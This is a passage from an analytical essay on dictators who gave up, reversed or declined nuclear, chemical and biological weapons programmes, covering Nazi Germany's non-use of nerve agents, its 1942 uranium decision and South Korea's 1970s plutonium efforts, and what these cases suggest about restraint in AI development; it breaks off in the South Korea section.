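# Dictators who gave up or declined dangerous weapons programmes, and what their restraint suggests about AI

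## What counts as restraint by a dictator

Only a short list of cases can help answer whether, and why, rulers with few checks on their power have given up nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rulers range from Adolf Hitler, whose forces never fired the nerve agents that German factories had made, to Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who agreed in 2013 to hand over his chemical arsenal but did not hand over all of it. They also include a South Korean general, a Libyan colonel, the first president of Kazakhstan and several others, and their reasons had little in common.

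Some people cite these cases in debates about AI to challenge many people's assumption that a powerful technology must spread to everyone able to build it. Carl Robichaud, a grant-maker on nuclear risk writing in the magazine Asterisk, offers the bomb as a counterexample, since only nine countries have it. Others want help designing treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for rules on AI from five international security agreements and the ways states broke them.

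"Restraint" covers four acts. Non-pursuit means never starting a weapons programme that was within reach. Mexico is a fair example. Under the long rule of the Institutional Revolutionary Party, it arguably had the industry and the scientists to start one, but it instead led the negotiation of the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a zone free of nuclear weapons. Reversal means stopping a programme before it has produced usable weapons, as Park Chung-hee of South Korea did, at least officially, in the mid-1970s. Dismantlement means giving up or destroying finished weapons, as Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan did when he let the Soviet warheads on his territory go to Russia. Non-use means keeping weapons but not using them in war, and the standard example is Hitler.

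Hitler and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya showed such different kinds of restraint that grouping them is not very informative. Hitler did not use his nerve agents, but he kept them and could have changed his mind on any day of the war, so his case bears on deterrence and hardly at all on disarmament. In 2003 Gaddafi gave up a nuclear programme that had produced no bomb and might never have produced one. That is some evidence about what a ruler will accept in exchange for an uncertain prospect, but poor evidence that he would part with a nuclear weapon he could already fire. Libya is therefore not an example of a dictator giving up the bomb.

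Restraint also requires a decision by the ruler. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. A ruler who loses a reactor to an air strike has not shown restraint, whatever he does next, and neither has one whose engineers failed. Non-pursuit is hard to identify because it leaves no event to date and no equipment to count, and from outside a ruler who chose not to start can look just like one who could not. Reversal is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a government can stop work on a bomb and keep its nuclear latency, the technical ability to build one fairly quickly. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, counts two dozen countries that keep some latency as a hedge.

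### Which rulers count

People use the word "dictator" loosely, so political scientists have had to define it more precisely. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, classifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a personalist dictatorship, one person, either a soldier or a civilian, controls all three, and no party or army can overrule him.

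*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), a study of regime type and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, measures the same thing with eight questions about the leader, including whether high office depends on his favour, whether country specialists regard the politburo or its equivalent as a rubber stamp, whether he personally controls the security forces, and whether he has created new ones loyal to himself. Such rulers tend to fill important posts with relatives, cronies or people too weak to threaten them, and they set several police and paramilitary forces to watch the army and one another. A well-organised state can still be personalist. Way and Weeks put Stalin's Soviet Union in this category, although it had a highly developed bureaucracy.

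Under party rule, the party is an institution independent of its leader. Officials rise partly by merit and seniority, and together they can remove a leader, as they did Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. CNAS, a Washington think tank, gives China after Mao, Vietnam and Laos as examples of such collective leadership (CNAS 2021). In a junta, such as those that ran Argentina and Brazil, senior officers share power, the normal military hierarchy survives, and the leader knows that his colleagues can stage a coup.

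South Africa fits none of these descriptions. Geddes and colleagues classify the country before 1994 as an oligarchy, a regime whose leaders win competitive elections in which most of the population cannot vote. F. W. de Klerk, who ended its nuclear weapons programme, answered to a party, a parliament and a white electorate. He was not a dictator, and he belongs in the discussion only because South Africa is the one state that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up.

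Some dictators are hard to classify. Way and Weeks treat Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, while Geddes's earlier typology put both under single-party rule. The data set begins in 1946 and so excludes Hitler, though with an SS loyal to him personally he would count as personalist on most of the eight questions. A ruler's type still affects how much his case can prove. Way and Weeks argue that a personalist ruler has unusually strong reasons to want the bomb, because it protects him from foreign attack and puts the new military power in the hands of scientists, whereas a stronger army would empower generals who might overthrow him. He also has fewer colleagues who can object to the expense. If they are right, restraint by Gaddafi or by Saddam Hussein of Iraq is more surprising than restraint by a committee of officers, and should carry more weight.

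### The weapons and the treaties

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread early, and countries of modest means, including Pakistan and North Korea, built one through persistence. But producing fissile material requires large, specialised and expensive plants, and the main exporters of nuclear equipment have coordinated their controls since the 1970s. Such an effort is difficult to hide but not impossible. Iraq had a covert programme whose extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Finished warheads are few and countable, which makes them easier to guard and to hand over than chemical or biological weapons.

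The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 members. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets unequal obligations. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to pass nuclear weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting material from peaceful uses. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

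Those checks have a history of gaps. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the government declares which materials and sites the inspectors will see, and in the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it binds only the states that volunteer for it, about 140 by Robichaud's figure. The treaty also permits enrichment for civilian purposes, so a patient government can come very close to a weapon without breaking a rule. The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but according to Wasil and colleagues, its board can refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the members' latest five-yearly review deadlocked over Iran in May 2026,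 after similar failures in 2015 and 2022.

Chemical weapons are easier to obtain, since a country with a chemical industry already has much of the equipment and many of the skills. A production site can also pass for a civilian factory. But a large arsenal is bulky, which makes it hard to hide and a burden to its owner. Eight states declared and destroyed a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical weapons treaty. The United States destroyed the last item, a sarin-filled rocket in Kentucky, in July 2023, twenty-six years after the treaty took effect.

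That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges members to destroy any they have. It covers any toxic chemical that someone intends for a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the treaty's lists. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, and its background paper in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) describes how. Members declare their stocks and factories, inspectors visit the declared sites regularly, and any member can request a challenge inspection of another. On paper, this is the most thorough of the three systems, but it still starts from a declaration, and OPCW staff found significant gaps in Syria's.

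UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) calls biological weapons "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with the other two classes. Much of the same laboratory work serves medicine, and because living agents multiply, a government that destroys its stock can later grow another from very little. Destruction is therefore weak evidence that the government has changed its mind. The main difficulty for the owner is control, because a contagious disease may spread back to its own population.

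The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Defensive research remains legal, so whether a laboratory's work is allowed often depends on its purpose, and the convention has no inspectors to check. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their high-containment laboratories, biodefence research and past weapons programmes, but nobody verifies these reports. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that a member that suspects another of a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union, which had a veto on the Council, ran a secret biological weapons programme that defectors revealed.

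The evidence for a claim that a ruler "gave up" his weapons depends on the type of weapon. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and watch rockets being burned, but for biological weapons they have mostly had to rely on what governments told them.

### The main cases

The table gives the explanation that writers on each case most often put forward. Several of these explanations are in dispute.

| Ruler | Dates | Weapon | What existed | Kind of restraint | Main cause proposed |
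|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler, Germany | 1939–45 | Chemical | Nerve agents in quantity | Non-use | Fear of retaliation |
| Adolf Hitler, Germany | 1942 | Nuclear | Research; no working reactor | Reversal, loosely | A bomb seemed too distant to affect the war; some accounts add fear of an uncontrolled reaction |
| Park Chung-hee, South Korea | 1970s | Nuclear | Plans and purchasing talks; no bomb | Reversal | Pressure from the United States |
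| Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan | 1970s–1988 | Nuclear | Research reactor and laboratory work; no bomb | Reversal | Pressure from the United States |
| F. W. de Klerk, South Africa (not a dictator) | 1989–91 | Nuclear | A small finished arsenal | Dismantlement | The weapons had lost their purpose |
| Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan | 1991–95 | Nuclear | Soviet warheads on its soil | Dismantlement | Little use for them; economic and security assistance |
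| Stanislav Shushkevich, then Alexander Lukashenko, Belarus | 1991–96 | Nuclear | Soviet warheads on its soil | Dismantlement | Little use for them; economic and security assistance |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | 1991 | Chemical, biological, nuclear | Chemical and biological weapons; a nuclear programme without a bomb | Dismantlement; reversal for nuclear | Military defeat, inspections and sanctions |
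| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 2003 | Nuclear, chemical | Nuclear equipment but no bomb; a stock of mustard agent | Reversal for nuclear; dismantlement for chemical | Relief from sanctions |
| Leonid Brezhnev and successors, Soviet Union | 1972 to early 1990s | Biological | A large secret programme | None: signed the ban and carried on | The ban had no inspections |
| Bashar al-Assad, Syria | 2013–14 | Chemical | A declared stockpile and undeclared remnants | Partial dismantlement | Threat of American air strikes |

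The single word in the last row's "cause" column covers more than one pressure. Assad faced a threat from Washington, but Arab News' *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* also records pressure from Russia, the stronger state that protected him and on which he depended for arms and diplomatic cover. Both pressures came within the same few weeks, so we cannot know whether either alone would have been enough.

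The table has no row for non-pursuit because there is no event to put a date on. It leaves out Ukraine, which also gave up Soviet warheads, because Ukraine was choosing its presidents in competitive elections at the time. North Korea's rulers, who built the bomb, are missing because the table lists only rulers who held back or claimed to. Readers can therefore use it to look for causes of restraint, but not to estimate how often dictators stop.

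## Fear of retaliation and of an uncontrolled reaction in Nazi Germany

During the Second World War, Germany made nerve agents in bulk but never used them in battle, stayed almost entirely out of germ warfare, and in 1942 gave up trying to build an atomic bomb. These decisions had different causes, but mercy was not one of them, since the same government murdered millions of civilians, a large share of them with poison gas. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from the armaments minister Albert Speer and the chemist Otto Ambros, who gave their accounts after the war, when both had reasons to present themselves as moderating influences.

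### Tabun and the meeting of May 1943

Nerve agents such as tabun and sarin kill within minutes by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles. Chemists at I.G. Farben, Germany's dominant chemical company, discovered them in the 1930s, and the Allied armies had nothing like them. According to Albert Speer's memoir *Inside the Third Reich* (1970), German factories could produce 1,000 tons of tabun and 3,100 tons of mustard gas a month until Allied bombers hit the chemical industry in the summer of 1944. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that Germany had 7,000 tons of shells and bombs filled with tabun. German attacks with these agents "would have been devastating" and might have changed the outcome of the war, according to the US Army's medical textbook on chemical weapons, quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017).

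Ambros was Farben's leading expert on poison gas. On 15 May 1943 he briefed Hitler at the supreme headquarters in East Prussia, with Speer and members of the General Staff in the room. He later described the conversation to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which was trying him and other Farben managers. Poison gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour. Ambros showed a table of the General Staff's requirements, current production and stocks, and Hitler was disappointed to learn that for most types the supply was less than half the requirement. He then asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that countries with plenty of oil could probably make more mustard gas than Germany could. Hitler accepted this but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun.

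Ambros replied that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad. He said that it had been publicised as early as 1902 and that sarin appeared in patents. If Germany used these gases, he added, other countries could soon copy them and make them in much larger quantities.

Ambros was wrong about what the Allies knew. Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor whose research HistoryNet describes, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. Farben held a patent, but the government had issued it in secret, so foreign chemists could not read it. When the Red Army overran the tabun plant in Poland, its officers were astonished by what they found. Dinan concludes that Ambros misled Hitler deliberately, because as a member of Farben's board he must have known that the patent was secret. Dinan also suspects that Speer, who opposed gas warfare, brought Ambros to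 the meeting so that they could talk Hitler out of using gas.

Ambros may have misled Hitler deliberately, but his own testimony counts against it. As a defendant accused of war crimes, he had a strong motive to tell American judges that he had lied to Hitler and so saved Allied soldiers, yet he never did. He told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he had spoken objectively, as a technical expert, and confirmed this when his lawyer asked. His silence is not conclusive, because he may not have wanted Germans to know that he had deceived their leader in wartime. Dinan has shown that Ambros gave false information, but only infers that Ambros intended to mislead Hitler.

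The briefing probably did not decide anything by itself, either. According to HistoryNet, Hitler walked out and the question was closed. But Ambros remembered the same conference going on to discuss an army proposal to expand tabun production, which was due to go ahead until it was withdrawn a few months later. He also had the impression that Hitler did not want to use gas in the first place, although people around him did. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal credited Ambros only with having "participated in dissuading" Hitler.

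### Why the gas stayed in store

The Allies could have retaliated without nerve agents, so the false belief about Allied nerve agents mattered less than it seems to. Britain and the United States had mustard gas and phosgene, and by 1943 they had far more bombers than Germany could stop. Speer cites a British report of August 1944 that put Britain's stocks at 32,000 tons, enough to contaminate 965 square miles of Germany, an area larger than Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne, Essen, Frankfurt and Kassel combined. (He took the figures from David Irving, whom a British court later found to have falsified history, so they need a better source.) Most German civilians had no adequate masks. Hitler ordered a crash programme in the autumn of 1944, and factories reached 2.3 million masks a month, but equipping the cities was still going to take a long time.

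The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* lists several other explanations, which it calls speculative. One is Hitler's experience in October 1918, when a British gas attack in Flanders temporarily blinded him. Some historians think this left him with a horror of gas as a weapon. It may have, but a personal horror is hard to reconcile with the gas chambers, or with his order late in the war that poison gas production must not fall under any circumstances.

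Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, gave a different reason at Nuremberg for not using gas. The German army was short of fuel and moved its supplies by horse, and nobody had a gas mask that fitted a horse. This is mostly a version of the retaliation theory, because the lack of masks mattered only if gas reached the horses, and the main danger was that the enemy would use it.

Shortages of raw materials are a more likely explanation for Germany's restraint, at least for part of the war. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of the newest agents were not available in deliverable form when the war began. Germany then won its early campaigns without gas, and growing shortages gave it another reason to put its effort elsewhere. He also cites fear of Allied retaliation, which influenced at least the armed forces. His account fits the years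 up to 1941 well, since a government that is winning has little reason to start a kind of war it might lose. It explains much less about 1944, when Germany was losing and had thousands of tons of tabun in store. Shortages would have limited how long a gas campaign could last, but Hitler could still have ordered a single attack on the crowded beaches of Normandy.

Speer used the shortage as an argument and may have exaggerated it. In October 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, that the chemical industry was "quite out of" certain basic materials and that tabun production would have to stop on 1 November. According to a footnote in his memoir, production of one of the materials that month was about half its 1943 level and production of the other was just over a quarter, so the shortage was severe but the factories had not run out.

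The best evidence about Hitler's motives comes from the same autumn. Robert Ley, the leader of the Nazi labour organisation and a chemist by training, told Speer over wine in his private railway carriage that the Führer had to use the new gas now. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, urged Hitler to do the same. Ambros also named these two party men as advocates of gas, along with a third, Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, a popular account, says senior officers pressed Hitler to use gas from early in the war, but Speer describes the generals of 1944 as silent. At a military conference Hitler hinted that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and speculated that the British and Americans would accept its use in the East because they too wanted the Russians stopped. Nobody voiced agreement, and he did not raise the subject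 again.

If Speer remembered this correctly, the one time Hitler is known to have raised the idea, he also gave a reason why Britain and America would not respond, which suggests that he feared they would. But fear of retaliation is only a partial explanation, because the discussion ended when his generals stayed silent, and more enthusiastic generals might have produced a different result. Historians face a similar problem in explaining why Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons in 1991.

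Deterrence is therefore the most likely main cause from about 1943 onwards, though specialists have not agreed on this. Raymond Zilinskas, who directed a programme on chemical and biological weapons at the Middlebury Institute, told the reporter whose article Hot Air reposted that the non-use was "a real mystery". But the competing explanations either apply to a different stage of the war or also depend on retaliation.

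### The ban on biological weapons

Hitler restricted biological weapons more than chemical ones. He explicitly forbade work on the offensive use of biological weapons, although German science could have supported a programme. Historians disagree about whether his subordinates obeyed.

Erhard Geissler, a retired professor of molecular biology and genetics, has made the fullest case that Nazi Germany did not develop biological weapons. His archival study is about 900 pages long, and its German title means "Biological weapons – not in Hitler's arsenals". The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons*, a March 2014 post by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, summarises his position. Geissler found no evidence of offensive biological research in Germany after some failed attempts at sabotage in the First World War, and he rejected the story that the SS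 had run a secret programme without Hitler's knowledge.

Klaus Reinhardt, a biologist at the University of Tübingen, challenged this in the journal *Endeavour* in December 2013. In January 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had ordered the creation of an institute to study insects that harm people. A scientist named Eduard May ran it in the grounds of the Dachau concentration camp. Reinhardt published May's research protocols, argued that May had been studying how mosquitoes could be used to spread malaria, and concluded that an offensive programme had existed.

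In a scathing reply, Geissler wrote that the relevant experiments were small tests in September 1944 of how long mosquitoes survived without food, and that most of Reinhardt's article was about May's life rather than weapons. He also denied that the protocols added anything to what historians had already published about the institute. Zanders sided with him but was hardly neutral, since he had overseen the 1999 volume containing Geissler's chapter on the German programmes.

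Geissler has the stronger case on the disputed evidence. How long mosquitoes survive without food would matter to someone planning to carry them to a target, but just as much to someone protecting troops from malaria. One series of small tests late in the war is weak evidence of a "programme". Yet the same ambiguity makes it hard to prove that nothing offensive was ever intended, especially in an SS institute that answered to Himmler. Even if Reinhardt is right, the work was tiny in scale, and a subordinate would have been doing it against Hitler's orders.

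Biological weapons are the closest the German record comes to a case of non-pursuit. Germany could have made them cheaply but does not seem to have tried. The mosquito experiments do not show why Hitler forbade them. He may have feared retaliation or an epidemic among his own troops, or he may simply have thought the weapons useless. Without knowing his motive, we cannot learn much from his ban about how to bring about another one.

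### The uranium decision of 1942

German scientists had a head start in nuclear physics. Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Berlin in December 1938, and by the following spring the war office had a secret project. By the winter of 1941–42 the army was asking whether the research would produce a weapon soon enough to influence the war. According to the historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review found that it would not, and the army handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian research body.

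A few months later, in June 1942, Speer and three senior officers heard lectures in Berlin by Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and others. Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist on the project, complained about a lack of money and about colleagues being drafted into the army. When Speer asked about bombs, Heisenberg said that one was possible in theory but that the technical groundwork would take at least two years, even with the fullest support. Speer offered generous support. A few weeks later the scientists asked for several hundred thousand marks and small amounts of metal. Rather put out, he suggested one or two million marks, but found that they could not use more than they had asked for. By the autumn he had asked again how long a bomb would take, been told three or four years, and scrapped the bomb project at the physicists' suggestion. He let them continue with a reactor, which the navy wanted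 for submarines.

Other accounts give similar delays. German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*, an introduction to secretly recorded conversations among the physicists, says they told Speer that a bomb would take three to five years. Heisenberg put it at about five in a later recollection on the website of Haigerloch, a town connected with the project. Klaus Gottstein adds that the physicists thought a bomb was beyond Germany's wartime means, and probably beyond its enemies' too.

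Germany could not spare the resources for an atomic project on the American scale. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the American project employed a thousandth of the US population at its peak. It spent about $1.8 billion in its last three years, more than a hundred times what it had spent in the three years before. Meanwhile, bombs were falling on German factories, and the army's large rocket was already absorbing money and engineers. German physicists had also mismeasured graphite and never discovered the error, so they committed themselves to heavy water, a scarcer material whose supply Allied saboteurs repeatedly attacked.

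The idea that anyone in Nazi Germany feared the bomb itself rests on a single passage in Speer's memoir. Speer wrote that Heisenberg had not given a final answer when asked whether a successful fission reaction could be controlled with absolute certainty or might go on spreading. Hitler, by Speer's account, was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star". He sometimes joked that the scientists would one day set the globe on fire, but said that this was a long way off and that he would not live to see it. Some writers on AI have since listed Heisenberg's uncertainty among the reasons Germany did not try to build a bomb.

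Speer's account gives little support to the theory that fear held Hitler back. He attributes the cancellation to the delay and the cost, and describes a Hitler who joked about the danger of an uncontrolled reaction and expected to be dead before it arose. On the same page, he says he is sure that Hitler would have dropped atomic bombs on England without a moment's hesitation. The order of events also fits the theory poorly, because the army had already concluded that a bomb would come too late when Speer asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be controlled. Hitler was barely involved, and nuclear fission comes up only once among some 2,200 recorded points from his conferences with Speer.

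The exchange with Heisenberg may also have been about whether a reactor could be controlled. His lecture dealt with a "uranium machine", meaning a reactor, and in June 1942 nobody had yet run one, so a careful physicist could not have guaranteed that the first would stay under control. A reactor that overheats endangers the people near it, but a fission reaction cannot spread through ordinary rock, air or water, which contain far too little fissile material. Speer or Hitler may have mistaken doubt about controlling a reactor for doubt about whether the reaction would spread across the planet.

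### How far to trust Speer

The memoir appeared more than 25 years after the conversations it describes, and Speer spent twenty of those years in prison. By then the physicist Arthur Compton had published his story of the American fear of igniting the atmosphere. Speer could have read about that fear and let it shape his memory of his own meeting, though nobody can show that he did.

Speer gave an earlier account on 21 June 1946, when the American prosecutor Robert Jackson asked him in court about atomic research. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he blamed Germany's lag on the loss of its best experts to America and said that the country was one to two years from results. He did not mention a runaway reaction, but this is weak evidence because Jackson had not asked about one. The conflicting dates in Speer's memoir are harder to excuse. He first says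 that a bomb might have been ready in 1945 if Germany had given up everything else, and a few paragraphs later that 1947 was the earliest possible date.

Gitta Sereny, who interviewed Speer at length for her biography *Albert Speer* (1995), found him contradicting himself on a simpler point. He told her that his grandfather had left no money, so Speer's father had to become an apprentice instead of going to university. But on the first page of his memoir, Speer describes the same grandfather as a prosperous architect.

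The physicists are no more reliable as witnesses. In August 1945 ten of them were held at Farm Hall, an English manor where the British recorded their conversations. They had believed they were well ahead of the Allies, and the news of Hiroshima amazed them. According to *Bomb Apologetics*, they then constructed a self-serving story that they had failed because they wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler. Heisenberg continued in this vein when he later recalled that they could tell the government "with the best conscience" that no bomb was possible for years.

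Hitler may well have made the "glowing star" joke, but fear of an uncontrolled reaction deserves very little weight as a cause. The only evidence for it comes from one unreliable witness, who did not himself claim that it changed anything. Delay and cost have better support from the army's review, several people's recollections and the small sums that the scientists asked for.

### The same fear in America

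Physicists in the United States took a similar worry much further. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer led a group studying how a fission bomb might set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Edward Teller, a member of the group, noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on earth and asked whether it could start fusion in the air or the sea. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Compton. Ord quotes Compton's recollection of his reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind.

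The group did the calculations at once, and the results convinced Teller and his colleagues that the reaction could not run away. Teller and two others set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946. Air is mostly nitrogen, so the danger was that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release enough heat to make their neighbours fuse. A reaction can spread only if the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air, *G*, is larger than the rate at which fast-moving electrons radiate energy away, *L*.

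The three physicists deliberately inflated *G* by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release the most energy possible. Even so, *L* was thousands of times larger than *G* at lower temperatures and never fell below 1.6 times *G*. It fell that low only at billions of degrees, and a self-sustaining reaction would have needed that heat throughout a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. The bomb reached millions of degrees, and only at its centre. The physicists had already called a local reaction unreasonable to expect, and they judged an unlimited one even less likely. They still ended the report by calling for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

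The Americans tested the bomb in July 1945. Compton later said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The physics gives no such probability, and some readers of the 1946 report doubt his story.

Ord is less comfortable with how the scientists reached their answer. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider checked the work, and the scientists themselves badly wanted the bomb. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. He argues that if experts could make that error with more time and knowledge, they could have made one in 1942. He would have wanted a second team to work independently and another to argue against going ahead.

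His criticism of the procedure is fair, but the comparison with Castle Bravo is weaker. The 1954 scientists were making a best estimate of a bomb's power, whereas the 1946 report set an upper limit by assuming the worst at each uncertain step. A similar error in the report would have had to outweigh those worst-case assumptions and also make up the enormous shortfall in heat. The physicists had good reason to be confident, although the rest of the world had no say in whether that reason was good enough.

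### The argument over AI in 2026

This history became part of a dispute about AI in 2026, after employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter supporting efforts to slow automated AI development. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the greatest threat was an arms race with China. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, in his telling, thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Zhao feared that international rivalry would push AI developers into similar risks.

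A detailed reply went back to the 1946 report and rejected the comparison. The scientists raised the possibility of a catastrophe, but they investigated it and ruled it out, so they did not go into the test wondering whether everyone would die. The gas was nitrogen, which would not have burned in the ordinary sense. The reply also traced part of the popular version to a film scene, at best a dramatisation, in which Oppenheimer tells General Leslie Groves, the project's director, that the chances are "near zero".

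The reply is right about the history, though the report dates from the year after the test, so it is better evidence of how strong the argument was than of exactly what each person believed in July 1945. Zhao's worry about rivalry still stands without his example. Teller's question was about known reactions in a known gas, and a few physicists could put a limit on the answer, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for the behaviour of a highly capable AI system. How much uncalculated risk a ruler would accept is a different question from the one Compton faced.

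Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the US government spending so much without credible reports of German work. Yet Germany had already stepped back from building a bomb in 1942, before most of that money was spent. The Allies did not know this, so the German decision did not slow them down. Germany was not seeking restraint in return, but a government that wants its rivals in a race to hold back will not achieve that by stopping in secret.

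The uranium decision barely counts as restraint. Nothing in the record suggests that Hitler would have turned down a bomb if Heisenberg had promised him one within a year. Germany lacked the means, or at most made a sensible choice about where to use scarce resources. The nerve agents are a case of deterrence. Germany had them, and Hitler would probably have used them if he had been sure that British and American bombers would not retaliate. The ban on biological weapons is the only one of these decisions in which he seems to have refused a weapon that he could have had, and we know least about his motive for it.

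## Pressure from a protector on South Korea and Taiwan

Hitler had no stronger ally whose support he needed, so only his enemies could deter him. The rulers of South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s faced hostile communist neighbours and relied on the United States to defend them. Doubting that this protection would last, they began working towards a nuclear weapon, but they backed down because they could not manage without American help.

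The sequence was similar in both countries. A ruler came to doubt that his protector would fight for him, so he started a secret nuclear programme in case it didn't. The protector found out, often because the ruler had to go abroad to buy the equipment for making fissile material, and threatened to withhold something he depended on. The ruler then decided that a bomb several years away was worth less than the support he would lose at once.

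Such pressure depends on three conditions. The protector has to detect the programme early, since a ruler who already has a bomb needs protection less. The ruler has to depend on something that only the protector will supply, such as arms, loans, reactor fuel or, in current debates about AI, advanced chips. He also has to believe the threat, which is difficult because a protector usually defends an ally for its own reasons and would hurt itself by leaving. A threat to leave also confirms the fear that started the programme.

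### South Korea's search for plutonium

Park Chung-hee was a general who seized power in 1961 and later sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided his residence, the Blue House, and within days North Korea captured an American ship, the *Pueblo*. Washington responded by negotiating for a year to get the crew back. Early in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified records, quotes the historian Se Young Jang calling this "a major catalyst" for Park's decision to seek the bomb. In 1971 Nixon approached China without consulting Seoul.

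The resulting programme, Project 890, was small and badly run. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a CIA report of June 1978 that the agency released in 2005. A lone physicist had worked on a bomb design since 1972, and Park authorised a proper design effort in December 1974. About fifty people worked on the nuclear warhead and made little progress, while more than 250 worked on missiles. Park decided alone after a vague briefing, with no written study of the arguments for and against. This fits Way and Weeks's picture of a personalist ruler with few colleagues who can object, and it meant that Park could also cancel the project alone.

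South Korea had no plutonium, so Park needed a reprocessing plant to separate it from used reactor fuel. According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), American opposition blocked his officials' first approaches to American and Japanese companies in January 1972. By May they were talking to France, and in April 1975 they signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles. They also wanted a Canadian research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974.

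These purchases exposed the programme. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. By November Kissinger's aides had a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. A French diplomat confirmed that his country was negotiating to sell the plant. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits the CIA officer Richard Lawless with discovering the secret programme early in 1975, though by then the embassy had been suspicious for months. One American estimate was that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980, and another allowed ten years. Washington had time under both estimates because nobody had built the plant yet.

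### The threats to Seoul

Washington already had some control over the raw material. It claimed a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors, and Seoul accepted this interpretation of their nuclear agreement in the summer of 1975. Washington could also withhold a loan for Kori II, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, sent to Kissinger, contains a draft instruction for the embassy to warn that the French plant could jeopardise this loan.

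Kissinger hesitated, and his officials wondered whether he was reluctant to press an already nervous ally. Lodal and Elliott cautioned in a memorandum, which Burr reproduces in part, that even if the Americans stopped the sale, "the basic incentives for ROK [South Korean] nuclear weapons development will remain". Park made the same point in public that June, telling *The Washington Post* that if the United States removed its nuclear protection, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves".

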